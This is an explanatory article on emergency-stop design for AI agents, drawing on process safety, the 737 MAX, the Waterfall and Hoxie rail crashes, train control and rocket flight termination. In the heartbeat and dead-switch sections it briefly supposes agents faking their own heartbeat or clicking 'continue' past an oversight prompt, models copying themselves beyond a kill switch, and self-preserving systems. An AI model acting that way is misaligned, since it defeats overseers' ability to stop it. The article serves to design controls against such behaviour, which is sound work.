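# Shutdown designs for machines that act faster than their overseers

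## How much time a stop has, and what happens when nobody acts

An emergency shutdown system halts a machine or industrial process that is doing harm or is about to. Refineries and chemical plants routinely use such systems, and railways, rocket ranges and stock exchanges have their own versions. In 2026, American policymakers proposed an "AI kill switch" to do the same for artificial intelligence. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes this as a way to rapidly interrupt an AI system's operation, or restrict what it does, during a harmful incident.

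The concern is mostly with AI agents, which are programs built on a general-purpose AI model that carry out tasks by running code, sending messages or changing files without a person approving each step. An agent can finish many actions while a person is still reading about one of them. Most emergency stops rely on an overseer, the person or team responsible for stopping the machine, to notice the trouble, decide that it is real and activate the stop. Other stops work without an overseer. A train can brake because its driver has let go of a pedal, and an exchange can suspend trading because prices have fallen past a set limit. Whether such designs would suit AI agents depends on how much time there is before the harm occurs and what the agent does if nobody acts.

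### The response budget

The time between the first sign of trouble and the harm is the response budget. A stop works only if four delays fit inside it:

*detection time + decision time + time to send the stop + time for the machine to come to rest < time to harm*

Detection ends when a person or a monitoring program registers the sign. Decision ends when a person or a rule determines that a stop is warranted and which stop to use. With AI systems, choosing the stop can take a while. Feldgoise and colleagues list what people must work out before they can issue a shutdown order: where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A cloud provider or network operator may control the intervention instead of the company that built the AI system, in which case someone has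 to call them.

People tend to forget that software takes time to come to rest, because a program stops the moment someone kills it. But the jobs it has started on other computers carry on, and the messages it has sent stay sent. A stop that finishes too late has failed even if it began in time, so the total delay has to include everything up to the moment the stop takes full effect.

Engineers in the process industries, such as chemicals, oil refining and paper, use a closely related quantity called process safety time. It appears in IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for automatic safety systems in those industries (second edition, *Functional safety*, 2016). *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a white paper from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, defines it as the time from a failure in the process, or in its ordinary control system,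 to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing. The safety function must detect the failure and complete its action within that time, with an allowance for lag in the process itself, such as the time a vessel takes to cool. *Process Safety Time*, an entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, adds that the system should be quick enough under worst-case conditions, so the calculation can't rely on an average response time.

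Sources differ on when the period ends. *The Importance of Time*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, quotes a definition from the parent standard, IEC 61508, under which the period ends at the time by which the protective action must be complete. On that reading, the process lag is already subtracted. On the IEC 61511 reading, the designer still has to subtract it, and a designer who confuses the two will overestimate the time available.

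The *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining trade magazine, divides the time between a failure and the resulting accident at the trip point, the reading that triggers an automatic shutdown, or trip. The safety system has only the time after that point to act. In an invented example, a cooling pump fails, and the vessel it serves will burst 90 seconds later. If the pressure takes 60 seconds to reach the trip point, the sensor, logic and valve have a total of 30 seconds to respond. If the pressure keeps rising for 10 seconds after the valve shuts, they have only 20. The designer can give them more time by setting the trip point lower, but this causes more false trips, which are shutdowns without real danger.

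Process safety time starts when the failure occurs, even if nothing shows yet, while the response budget starts at the first sign of the failure. If a fault stays hidden for a minute, a minute of process safety time has already passed when the response budget starts.

A larger difference is that AI agents have no fixed process safety time. In Primatech's account, this time depends only on the process. Heat, pressure and the thickness of the steel determine it, so an engineer can estimate it before anyone builds the plant. How soon an agent could do harm depends on what it does next and on what its operators have allowed it to access. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the research for governments, singles out three features of the setting in which an AI system runs: how critical the systems around it are, what channels it has for affecting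 the world, and which actions it has authority to take. The report discusses these in relation to severe loss of control, but they also apply to ordinary accidents. An agent that can only read files may leave its overseer hours to respond, but one with permission to delete a company's live data may do the damage with its first wrong action. In that case the response budget is close to zero and no stop is fast enough, so the only remedy is to withhold the permission beforehand.

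### What the machine does in the meantime

Since nobody can confidently estimate an agent's time to harm, it helps to also measure exposure, which is how much the machine can still do between the first sign of trouble and the moment the stop takes effect. For an agent working at a steady pace, exposure is that pace multiplied by the time between those two points.

Suppose an agent takes 2 actions a second and its overseer needs 30 minutes to notice an alert, investigate it and shut the agent down. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* allows staff the same amount of time to rule out a false alarm before they should pause an activity. In 30 minutes, the agent takes 3,600 actions. If an automatic stop takes full effect after 5 seconds, the agent takes 10 actions. A hundred agents running in parallel would take 360,000 actions before the overseer stopped them, or 1,000 with the automatic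 stop.

If deciding takes 25 of the 30 minutes, a faster network connection to the off switch saves almost no time. Cutting the number of actions from thousands to tens requires the whole chain to finish in seconds, which no arrangement with a person in the middle can do reliably.

Exposure measures the number of actions, not the harm they do. Most of the 3,600 actions might be harmless file reads, while one of the 10 might delete something important. A quick stop limits the number of bad actions. Sandboxing limits the harm each one can do by confining the agent to an environment where its actions can affect little. Bengio and colleagues describe sandboxing as effective but unsuited to agents whose job is to act directly in the world. Stopping quickly matters most for those agents.

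### The person in the loop

The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", someone who watches the system and can overrule it. Bengio and colleagues regard this as essential in some safety-critical applications, but they also call it "often impractical", partly because decisions sometimes come too fast, as in a chat service with millions of users. The problem is worse with agents, which act directly instead of producing drafts for someone to review. People have fewer chances to step in, and may have none before a failure does harm.

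Their other main reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Studies in aviation and in monitoring work found that people missed problems the automation failed to flag and acted on its bad advice. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Another study they cite found that three months after getting AI support, clinicians were 6% worse at spotting tumours without it.

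Neither study put a person in charge of a running agent with a stop button, so the evidence is indirect, and the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Still, the studies suggest that decision time has no dependable upper limit. An overseer who trusts the system may mistake the alert for a glitch and never decide to stop the system. Remedies for the bias can also lengthen the delay. Bengio and colleagues say that making people think slowly and deliberately counteracts mental shortcuts, but a short response budget leaves no time for that.

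A person can recognise trouble that no designer foresaw, whereas an automatic stop responds only to what it measures. That is a good reason to let people stop the machine as well, but it doesn't justify a design that is safe only if they do so within seconds.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX assumed about its pilots

Boeing relied on that kind of assumption in the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down whenever a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. A faulty sensor could trigger MCAS in normal flight. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still read high. To end the cycle, the crew had to flip two cutout switches on the control stand.

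*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing assessed the danger. Boeing rated an unintended activation as "major", a category for failures that reduce control or add to the crew's workload, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It based the rating on assumptions, permitted by US aviation guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow procedures they had memorised.

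Federal guidelines take an "immediate" pilot response to mean one within four seconds, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the aircraft for the US Congress. Yet the committee's *Final Committee Report* recounts that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), although its hazard assessments recorded that a reaction slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic. About six more seconds of human delay could therefore turn the same fault from a major hazard into a catastrophic one. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* names the four-second assumption as one of the factors behind the "major" rating.

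The rating affected the design because, in aircraft certification, more severe hazards carry stricter requirements for equipment, procedures and training. In effect, the design relied on the pilots' assumed speed instead of on engineering.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate the broken sensor that would cause that movement in real life. On the accident flights, the broken sensor triggered MCAS and also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, along with warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline pilots therefore had several problems to recognise at once, while the test pilots had only one. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how the extra alerts would affect the airline pilots' response.

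Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In about the last six minutes of the flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew repeatedly countered it, but not fully at the end. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people.

Boeing's reasoning had some support. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and landed safely, so the procedure could work if a crew reached it in time. But that crew also went through several automatic movements before finding the procedure, and the NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB chairman, described a gap between the assumptions behind the certification and what these crews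 faced.

The NTSB's remedy kept pilots in the loop. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for every alert that could accompany a failure, to develop validated ways of testing assumptions about pilots' reactions, and to require displays that show crews which action to take first. Overseers of AI agents should be tested in a similar way, because a drill with one clear alert, at a time when everyone expects it, tests only the easy case.

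### Stop commands and permission to continue

Shutdown designs also differ in what the machine does when no signal arrives. With a stop command, the machine runs until someone or something orders it to stop, while with permission to continue, it stops unless it keeps receiving that permission.

While everything works, a machine that runs until it receives a stop command can look the same from outside as one that needs permission to keep running. If the wire to the overseer is cut, the machine that needs permission stops, but the other keeps running, and nobody may find out until they press the stop button and nothing happens. The machines respond the same way when a monitoring program crashes or a human overseer falls asleep or leaves the building, because then neither commands nor permission are sent. Engineers call a system fail-safe when a fault, a lost signal or a lost power supply leads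 to the safe condition, and requiring permission to continue is the natural way to achieve this.

A machine that needs a continuing permission signal to run won't necessarily stop when its overseer is absent. A monitor can freeze while still sending the signal, and a computer can keep sending it long after the person it stands in for has gone home. The signal has to come from whatever must be present for the machine to run safely. If the danger is an unattended machine, the signal has to depend on a person being there, as it does with a dead-man switch. Permission also doesn't protect against trouble the overseer has failed to see, because the overseer will go on granting it.

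Requiring permission doesn't necessarily stop an agent quickly either. If each grant lasts 10 minutes and the overseer collapses just after giving one, an agent taking 2 actions a second can take 1,200 more before the grant expires. Shorter grants reduce that number, but they require more renewals, and a harmless fault during any renewal can stop useful work.

A stop's speed and its behavior when no signal arrives are separate properties. An automatic trip is quick because no person has to detect the problem or decide to stop, but if it has to send a stop command over a wire, a cut wire defeats it. A permission that a supervisor renews by hand each morning still works if the wire is cut, because the machine stops when the permission lapses, but that may be hours too late. A machine that is fast and can break in unforeseen ways needs both an automatic decision to stop and a safe default when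 no signal arrives.

### When "off" is the wrong place to stop

Each of these designs needs a safe state, a condition in which the machine does no further harm. Under IEC 61511, the purpose of a safety system is to "achieve or maintain a safe state of the process". Analog Devices explains that the safe state for a large spinning motor is usually to stop it spinning, unless it is powering an airplane in flight. Cutting an aircraft's engines at altitude puts it in more danger, so its safe state is steady flight followed by a landing.

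Stopping software partway through a task can cause problems too. Suppose an agent is moving money between two accounts and is stopped after the withdrawal but before the deposit. The money is then in neither account. Databases guard against this with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all roll back. An agent working across several companies' systems often has no transaction covering the whole task, so a stop can leave incomplete changes that someone has to fix by hand. Similarly, if a trading program is switched off after buying shares but before selling them, its owner still holds the shares, with nobody managing the position, and loses money if the price falls. Selling everything at once may be no better, since a hurried sale can push the price down.

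A shutdown can cut power to one chip or to a whole data centre, and Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. An overseer who has only the broad switch will hesitate to use it, which adds to decision time.

Reaching a safe state usually takes longer than halting, and the response budget should include the extra time. If a program stops in a second but undoing its half-finished work takes a minute, reaching a safe state takes about a minute. The clean-up is better left to a separate, simpler program than to the agent itself, because the agent has just given the overseer cause for alarm.

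The Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a form of this problem. The flight data are consistent with the crew moving the cutout switches, which disconnected MCAS from the stabilizer. But the stabilizer stayed tilted towards nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling hard on the controls to hold level flight. The switches had also disconnected the electric trim, the powered system for correcting the stabilizer's position. The flight data recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs from the pilots about 32 seconds before impact, consistent with the switches no longer being in the cutout position. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

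## The train driver's dead-man control

A dead-man switch triggers when a regular sign of human presence or approval stops. On a train, it is traditionally a handle or pedal that the driver has to hold in position while the train is moving. If the driver collapses or leaves the cab, it springs back, which cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes, so the train travels only its braking distance before stopping.

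The device senses force, not attention, so it works only if the force disappears when the driver is no longer in control. On the Tangara, a double-deck electric train that entered service in New South Wales, Australia, in 1988, drivers had to hold either a pedal in a middle position or a twist grip on the power lever. For a driver using the pedal, pressing too hard triggered the emergency brake just as letting go did. The train braked only if neither control was in its set position, so one stuck control was enough to keep it running.

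### Waterfall

On 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara train carrying 47 passengers and two crew overturned on a curve south of Waterfall station, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the final report of the government's safety investigation, describes the train's last 88 seconds. Soon after leaving the station, the driver applied full power, and it stayed on. About 70 seconds later, the train entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at roughly 117 km/h, slightly faster than the speed at which it would tip over. The investigators thought it highly probable that the driver was already incapacitated. A separate Special Commission of Inquiry determined that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to a summary held by Research Data Australia.

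The pedal should have stopped the train, but the driver weighed about 118 kg and his legs probably held it down. To check this, the investigators put three police volunteers of the same height and weight in a train simulator and had them act unconscious. The legs of someone over 110 kg could hold the pedal in position by weight alone, and one foot was enough if the legs were crossed. The investigators then repeated some of the scenarios on a real train and got the same result.

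Measurements from this train and five others help explain how a limp leg could keep the pedal set. Setting the pedal took between 84 and 96 newtons of force, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. A limp leg therefore had to supply only about half the force that a conscious driver had used to set it.

After the crash, the investigators tested the dead-man components and found that they worked correctly. The pedal had detected pressure, as designed, but the pressure came from a driver who was no longer able to drive.

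The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known of the weakness for more than 14 years. In November 1988, an instructor wrote to the Tangara project manager that the weight of his own legs would hold the pedal down. The manufacturer at first couldn't reproduce this, then calculated in 1991 that it could happen with a driver heavier than 115 kg. Letters and risk assessments followed, but nobody fixed the problem. Every 90 days, maintenance staff tested the pedal by pressing it with a foot until a light came on, which showed that the pedal could detect a foot but not that the train would stop if the driver became incapacitated.

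Some drivers also appear to have bypassed the pedal on purpose. Investigators found wear marks under the driver's desk in all 29 Tangara cars they sampled at random, consistent with someone wedging a flag handle between the desk and the pedal. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, and there was no sign that the Waterfall driver had ever wedged the pedal. But drivers had complained that the controls caused something like repetitive strain injury, which may be one reason some looked for a way to rest their feet and hands.

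The railway had a human backup, a guard at the other end of the train with his own emergency brake. He had about 70 seconds to notice the speed, decide it was wrong, probably try to call the driver, wait for an answer and then brake. He realised the train was out of control only when it failed to slow at the usual place, and by then it was too late. His training had not covered how to recognise a speeding train, and many trains ran fast on that stretch.

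### The alerter

An alerter addresses the pedal's weakness by requiring a fresh response at intervals. *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action*, a 2015 safety advisory from the US Federal Railroad Administration, explains the sequence. A timer runs while the train moves and restarts each time the driver uses one of certain controls. If the driver uses none of them for long enough, an alarm sounds in the cab, which the driver can silence with a reset button. If the driver still doesn't respond, the alerter cuts the power to idle and applies the brakes until the train stops.

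Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the time before the alarm on freight locomotives depends on speed:

*interval in seconds = 2,400 ÷ speed in miles per hour*

The actual setting may differ from the formula's result by up to 10 seconds, and below 20 mph the interval is between 110 and 130 seconds. The formula gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. In both cases the train covers two-thirds of a mile, because the speed cancels out. The rule in effect sets how far a train may go without a sign of life from its driver, not counting braking distance.

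The rest of the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, lists what counts as a response, such as moving the throttle, brake valve or horn handle. Newer alerters must also show a warning light at least five seconds before the alarm. Before a train departs, the crew must test the alerter by letting the timer run out until the brakes apply. Unlike the Tangara pedal test, this checks what happens when the driver does nothing.

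An alerter would probably have kept the Waterfall train upright. An expert study for the Special Commission concluded that the type fitted to another fleet in the state would have slowed the train enough. But the margin was thin. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, only the more advanced alerters, which adjust to speed and to the driver's actions, could complete their cycle in under 60 seconds. Its investigators warned that on another stretch of line a train might reach overturning speed sooner than that. An alerter is harder to fool than a pedal, but it can't wholly replace one because the pedal responds at once.

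The *Automated monitoring* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires an alerter on passenger locomotives ordered since September 2000. Older ones may have either an alerter or a dead-man control on lines without certain automatic signalling systems. After a 1988 collision between two Conrail trains, one with a crew short of sleep, the NTSB concluded that an up-to-date alertness device would have stopped that train in time.

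Even a fresh response doesn't show that the driver is awake if something else produced it. At 2:28 a.m. on August 17, 2014, two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas, killing the engineer and conductor of the southbound train. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* attributes the collision to both of them having fallen asleep. Their locomotive had an alerter and a horn sequencer, a device that sounds the long-long-short-long pattern for road crossings after the driver presses a switch. On this series of 40 locomotives, every horn blast reset the alerter, including those the sequencer produced by itself. The sequencer ran for about four of the last five minutes before the crash. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016) quotes the board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying the alerters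 "were acting from automated events as if they had been human inputs".

The Federal Railroad Administration could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision, though one could have sounded during two periods. The NTSB later named the sequencer as a contributing cause. Current rules require the driver's own action to reset the timer, and Union Pacific has modified the locomotives.

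Rewiring doesn't solve another problem at Hoxie. While the horn was sounding, the driver changed the throttle once, and he switched the sequencer off less than a minute before the impact, yet he did not respond to the signals telling him to slow down and stop. An alerter can detect that someone moved a lever, which is better evidence than the weight of a leg, but it doesn't show that the person understands what is happening.

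### Permission that arrives by radio

The NTSB also found that a working positive train control system would have prevented the Hoxie collision. Such a system brakes the train when the crew fails to obey a signal. Europe has a similar system, the European Train Control System (ETCS). On lines where ETCS works by radio, a control centre called the radio block centre sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a given point. A computer on the train calculates when the train must brake to stop there, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't slow down.

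The permission also depends on the radio link. The European Union Agency for Railways' *T_NVCONTACT* page defines the setting of that name as the longest time a train may go without a safe message from the centre before it reacts. DB Netz (2022), then the operator of Germany's main rail network, set this to 40 seconds on its lines, after which the train applies its ordinary service brake. At 200 km/h, a train covers about 2.2 km in that time, but it still can't pass the end of the track already granted to it (its movement authority), which limits the danger.

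The German setting counts from when the centre created the last message that the train received. If a message spends 30 seconds in a queue, the train can run for only 10 more seconds after receiving it. If the count started on arrival, a late message would be treated as new, and a fault that kept delivering old messages could keep the train moving after the centre had failed.

In ETCS, the regular signal comes from the radio block centre, outside the train, and guards against the train running onto track that isn't clear. A pedal or lever in the cab can't detect that danger. It guards against the driver falling asleep, which the radio block centre's messages don't reveal.

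### Cars that stop when the driver doesn't answer

UN Regulation 157 applies the same idea to automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake in place of the driver for part of a journey. *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes the first version as an assistant for traffic jams, limited to a single lane and 60 km/h. A later version allows 130 km/h and lane changes. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

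When the system meets a situation it can't handle, such as roadworks with missing lane markings, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre. A draft standard from ARAI, the Automotive Research Association of India, for the same kind of system defines this as an automatic procedure to minimise risks in traffic. A severe failure of the system or vehicle also triggers the manoeuvre. The car must be able to bring itself to a stop. Switching the software off at 130 km/h would be unsafe, as it would be in an aircraft in flight, so the software keeps driving until the car reaches a safe state.

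Under the draft, however, if avoiding an imminent collision would take hard braking, the car carries out an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. The system therefore waits for a response only when the driver has time to give one.

A rule that ends an AI agent's run when paged staff do not answer is a close counterpart. But the car's version relies on the automation to carry out the stop, which makes sense when the driver is missing and the software is sound. If staff were paged because of the agent's own behaviour, something other than the agent has to stop the run.

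### How often to ask

For an AI agent, the equivalent of an alerter is a heartbeat, a signal sent at fixed intervals. If the signal fails to arrive, the agent stops. A shorter interval limits how long the agent can keep acting after the signal is lost, but it makes false stops more likely.

Suppose 1,000 agents each need a heartbeat every 15 minutes, and the network loses 1 signal in 10,000. The group needs 96,000 signals a day, of which about 10 will go missing. If one missing signal stops an agent, there are about 10 false trips a day. If an agent stops only after two missing signals in a row, and the losses are independent, the chance of a false trip at any check falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, which is about one false trip every three years across the group.

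The cost is a longer wait when the signal has stopped for a good reason. In the worst case, the overseer disappears just after sending a heartbeat. With one missed signal, the agent runs for another 15 minutes. With two, it runs for 30, and at 2 actions a second it takes 3,600 actions, as many as it would have taken under the slow human overseer in the earlier example. In general, for *N* agents, a heartbeat every *T* seconds, a loss rate of *p* and a stop after *k* missed signals:

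*false trips a day ≈ N × (86,400 ÷ T) × pᵏ*

*longest wait = k × T*

Each extra missed heartbeat allowed adds only one interval to the wait but makes false trips 10,000 times rarer, so it is better to send heartbeats often and tolerate a few misses than to send them rarely and tolerate none. The table assumes 2 actions a second and a stop that takes effect immediately.

| Heartbeat every | Missed signals before a stop | False trips a day among 1,000 agents | Longest wait | Actions per agent in that time |
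|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 | 9.6 | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 0.001 | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 1,728 | 5 seconds | 10 |
| 5 seconds | 3 | 0.00002 | 15 seconds | 30 |

The last row's apparent advantage depends heavily on the losses being independent, and in practice they often aren't. If the server that sends the heartbeats goes down for one minute, every agent in the last row misses at least three signals and all 1,000 stop. With 15-minute heartbeats spread evenly over time, the same outage stops about 67 agents if they stop after one miss, and none if they stop after two. Whatever interval and number of misses the designer chooses, agents that can keep running through a one-minute outage can also run for a minute after their overseer has gone. A second server would cover many outages, provided that both servers stop sending heartbeats when the overseer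 withdraws approval.

The American alerter rule fixes the distance a train can travel between the driver's responses, so a faster train needs a response sooner. An agent's permission could likewise cover a fixed number of actions, with a time limit in case the agent sits idle. Permission for 200 actions would last 100 seconds at 2 actions a second, and 10 seconds at 20 actions a second. Riskier actions could use up more of the allowance.

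### Who should send an agent's heartbeat

Programmers already use heartbeats, but usually the program itself sends them to show that it hasn't crashed. These heartbeats don't detect misconduct, because an agent that is deleting the wrong files is still running and will send its heartbeat on time. For a safety stop, the signal has to come from the overseer or a separate monitor, as it comes from the control centre in ETCS. The timer also has to sit outside the agent, in something that can cut off the agent's access when the signal stops. Expiring credentials are one way to do that.

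If an agent can produce the heartbeat itself, the heartbeat isn't evidence that a person is overseeing it. Even an agent that isn't scheming might click "continue" on its overseer's computer, if it has access, because the prompt was blocking its task. A cryptographic signature helps only if the agent can't reach the key. A script that someone writes to save effort has the same flaw, which makes it the software equivalent of a horn sequencer. False trips tempt people to write such scripts, much as tiring controls may have tempted Tangara drivers to use the flag handle.

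The signal's content matters as much as its source. Evidence that somebody pressed a button is too weak. A useful heartbeat would include which agent it covers, when the sender created it and what the sender checked, so that nobody could reuse an old approval or apply it to a different task. The sender should issue it only after completing the check.

People alone can't approve heartbeats at the rates in the table. Even with 15-minute heartbeats, 1,000 agents need 96,000 approvals a day. At one minute each, that is 1,600 hours, or 200 people on eight-hour shifts. For each approval, a reviewer would have one minute to judge 1,800 actions, and would soon press the button out of habit.

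A more practical arrangement has two layers. A monitoring program checks each agent's recent actions every few seconds and sends the heartbeat only if it finds nothing wrong. A person renews the monitor's permission every hour or so, after examining a sample of what it approved. If the monitor crashes, the agents stop within seconds, and if nobody renews its permission, everything stops within the hour. The weak point is harm that the monitor doesn't recognise, which may continue until a person happens to sample it. The overseer can at least test the rest the way American train crews test an alerter, by withholding the signal before a run and checking that the agent stops.

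### Proposals for AI dead-switches

Participants in online discussions of AI safety have proposed a simpler "dead-switch". In one version, a switch with a mechanical timer cuts the power to a cluster of AI chips unless a person resets the timer. Another version gives people a week to reset it, then shuts down nearly all processing and memory but keeps enough running to avoid damaging the model. The advocates prefer shutdown by default to a tripwire, which fires only if it detects a particular warning sign. They also expect it to be easy to persuade companies to use the switch, since a company that trusts its model doesn't expect the switch to fire.

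The idea is useful against an AI system that has locked its operators out, because no one would have to regain control to stop it. Like any scheme that requires permission to continue, it helps much less with problems the operators haven't noticed. A week is also a very long time, in which an agent taking 2 actions a second would take about 1.2 million.

Critics point out that a switch works only on the hardware that contains it, so it fails if the developer has released the model publicly or if the model has copied itself elsewhere. One critic added that if people could guarantee that neither had happened, they would probably have solved the alignment problem, that of making an AI system's goals match what its developers intend, and wouldn't need the switch. That goes too far, because keeping a model on known machines is a security problem, and a company might manage it for a system whose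 goals it doesn't fully trust. One reply to the critics is that cutting power to much of a data centre would leave the model too weakened to copy itself, but the model could copy itself before the timer ran out.

Another objection is that a superintelligent system could get round any switch humans build. The advocates largely accept this and recommend the switch for the less capable systems that come before. They also accept that a badly built switch could give people a false sense of security.

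A stranger worry is blackmail. If an AI system acts to preserve itself, a person who controls the reset could threaten to let the timer run out unless the system obeyed. One suggested answer is to share control among several people. If all of them have to confirm, any one can still carry out the threat, and a single person off sick will cause a false trip. If one confirmation is enough, no one can carry out the threat alone and false trips become rare, but one careless or dishonest keyholder can keep the system running when everyone else wants it stopped.

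## Rockets that end their own flight

A rocket can't stop safely in mid-air the way a train can stop on its track. The closest it can get to a safe state is to fall as wreckage where there are no people. Large rockets therefore carry a flight termination system, a set of electrically fired charges. NASA explains that these charges rupture the propellant tanks and shut down the engines.

For most of the history of spaceflight, an officer on the ground decided when to fire a rocket's destruct charges. The FAA's *Flight Abort Hazard Control Strategy* describes the equipment involved. Radar and radio signals from the rocket gave its position, and computers plotted on a map where it would come down if its engines cut out at that moment. If this predicted impact point crossed a line on the map, the officer sent a destruct command by radio. This design depends on a stop command, so it fails if the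 tracking, the officer or the radio link fails.

In autonomous flight termination, a computer on the rocket does the officer's job by applying rules that people loaded before launch. Jonathan O'Callaghan, writing in Aerospace America, dates the change to 2017, when a SpaceX Falcon 9 flew from Cape Canaveral without an officer standing by to destroy it.

### Why the decision moved on board

NASA tested the idea on a small research rocket in April 2006. It wanted to shorten the reaction time, save money on tracking and communication equipment, and allow launches from places without that equipment.

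A human officer typically takes three to five seconds to decide, Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan, while an onboard computer takes milliseconds. In August 1998, an exposed wire shorted the guidance computer of a Titan IV about 40 seconds after lift-off, and the range destroyed the rocket by manual command at 45 seconds. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development*, its guidance for launch companies, says the human delay is usually the largest part of the total delay and very uncertain. Officers tend to take longer when the rocket looked normal until it failed.

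A few seconds matter because the predicted impact point moves faster and faster as the rocket gains speed. The limit has to be far enough from people to allow for this:

*distance from limit to people > speed of impact point × total delay + spread of debris*

Suppose a rocket's impact point is moving towards a coast at 5 km a second and the hardware takes 1 second to shut the engines down. With an automatic system, the point moves 5 km after crossing the limit. If an officer needs another 4 seconds, it moves 25 km. The limit then has to be 20 km further out to sea, and the range will destroy some rockets that were no danger to anyone.

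Ground stations also lose their line of sight to a rocket once it passes below their horizon, while an onboard unit keeps checking. Burton Catledge, a retired US Air Force colonel, told O'Callaghan that reconfiguring the older ground systems for a different launch often took 72 hours. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* quotes Lisa Valencia, who worked on NASA's version, as saying that a range could once fly only one rocket at a time, or two with its backup.

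### From sensors to charges

Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes NASA's prototype as an independent, self-contained unit with its own satellite navigation receivers and inertial sensors, which track movement by measuring acceleration and rotation. The receivers and sensors feed more than one processor, so a single failure need not disable the unit. The FAA expects a voting scheme to choose which readings to use when the sensors disagree.

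Each processor compares the readings with rules of several types, which the FAA guidance sets out:

| Rule | What the unit checks | What the rule guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Termination line | Whether the predicted impact point has crossed a line on the map | Veering off to the side |
| Maximum altitude | Whether the rocket is too high for its distance from the launch site | Climbing without moving away from the site |
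| Minimum altitude | Whether it is too low for that distance | Hitting the ground whole, with propellant on board |
| Vehicle health | Vibration, heat, rotation and electrical power | Damage to the termination system before it can act |
| Gate | Whether key readings are normal at a set point in the flight | Carrying a faulty rocket over a populated area |
| Data loss | How long position data have been missing | Crossing a limit unseen |

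The data-loss rule resembles a heartbeat, but its interval depends on where the rocket is. When all tracking data stop, a countdown begins, and the unit aborts the flight if the countdown reaches zero. The FAA wants the countdown to be long enough to outlast ordinary gaps in the signal, but short enough that the rocket can't reach a limit before time runs out. A rocket far from any limit can therefore fly without data for longer than one close to a coast.

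It is hard to choose how long to let a rocket fly after its data stops, because the data may stop when nothing is wrong with the rocket. In May 2017, a safety officer ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing contact with it. The company later traced the loss to a programming error in ground equipment. An onboard unit with its own sensors would not have depended on that equipment.

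If the rocket breaks a rule and the charges are armed, the unit fires them. An arm switch protects people working near the rocket before launch. According to NASA (2023), the US Space Force, which oversees range safety, lets operators build the switch into ground equipment and do without it once the crews have left. Late in the flight, operators usually disable the system so that an accidental firing can't scatter debris in orbit. The rocket must first pass a final gate, where one important test is whether it can reach an orbit that stays above 70 nautical miles (130 km).

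### People decide before launch

People decide before the flight what will trigger the rocket's destruction, so nobody has to press a button during it. Range safety officials set the rules, and engineers work out the limits by simulating failures, including a guidance fault that turns the rocket as fast as it can physically turn. Wayne Monteith, who oversaw the 2017 Falcon 9 launch for the Air Force, told O'Callaghan, "If there had been an anomaly, I was the one who approved it."

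Deciding before launch when to end a flight makes it harder to hesitate once the rocket is in the air. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village. China reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds. Wayne Eleazer, a retired Air Force officer, says the rocket had a termination system but officials chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. Their caution may have been justified, since the FAA says an abort should never put the public at more risk than letting the flight continue. But the FAA wants operators to make that comparison before launch, when they can simulate both outcomes.

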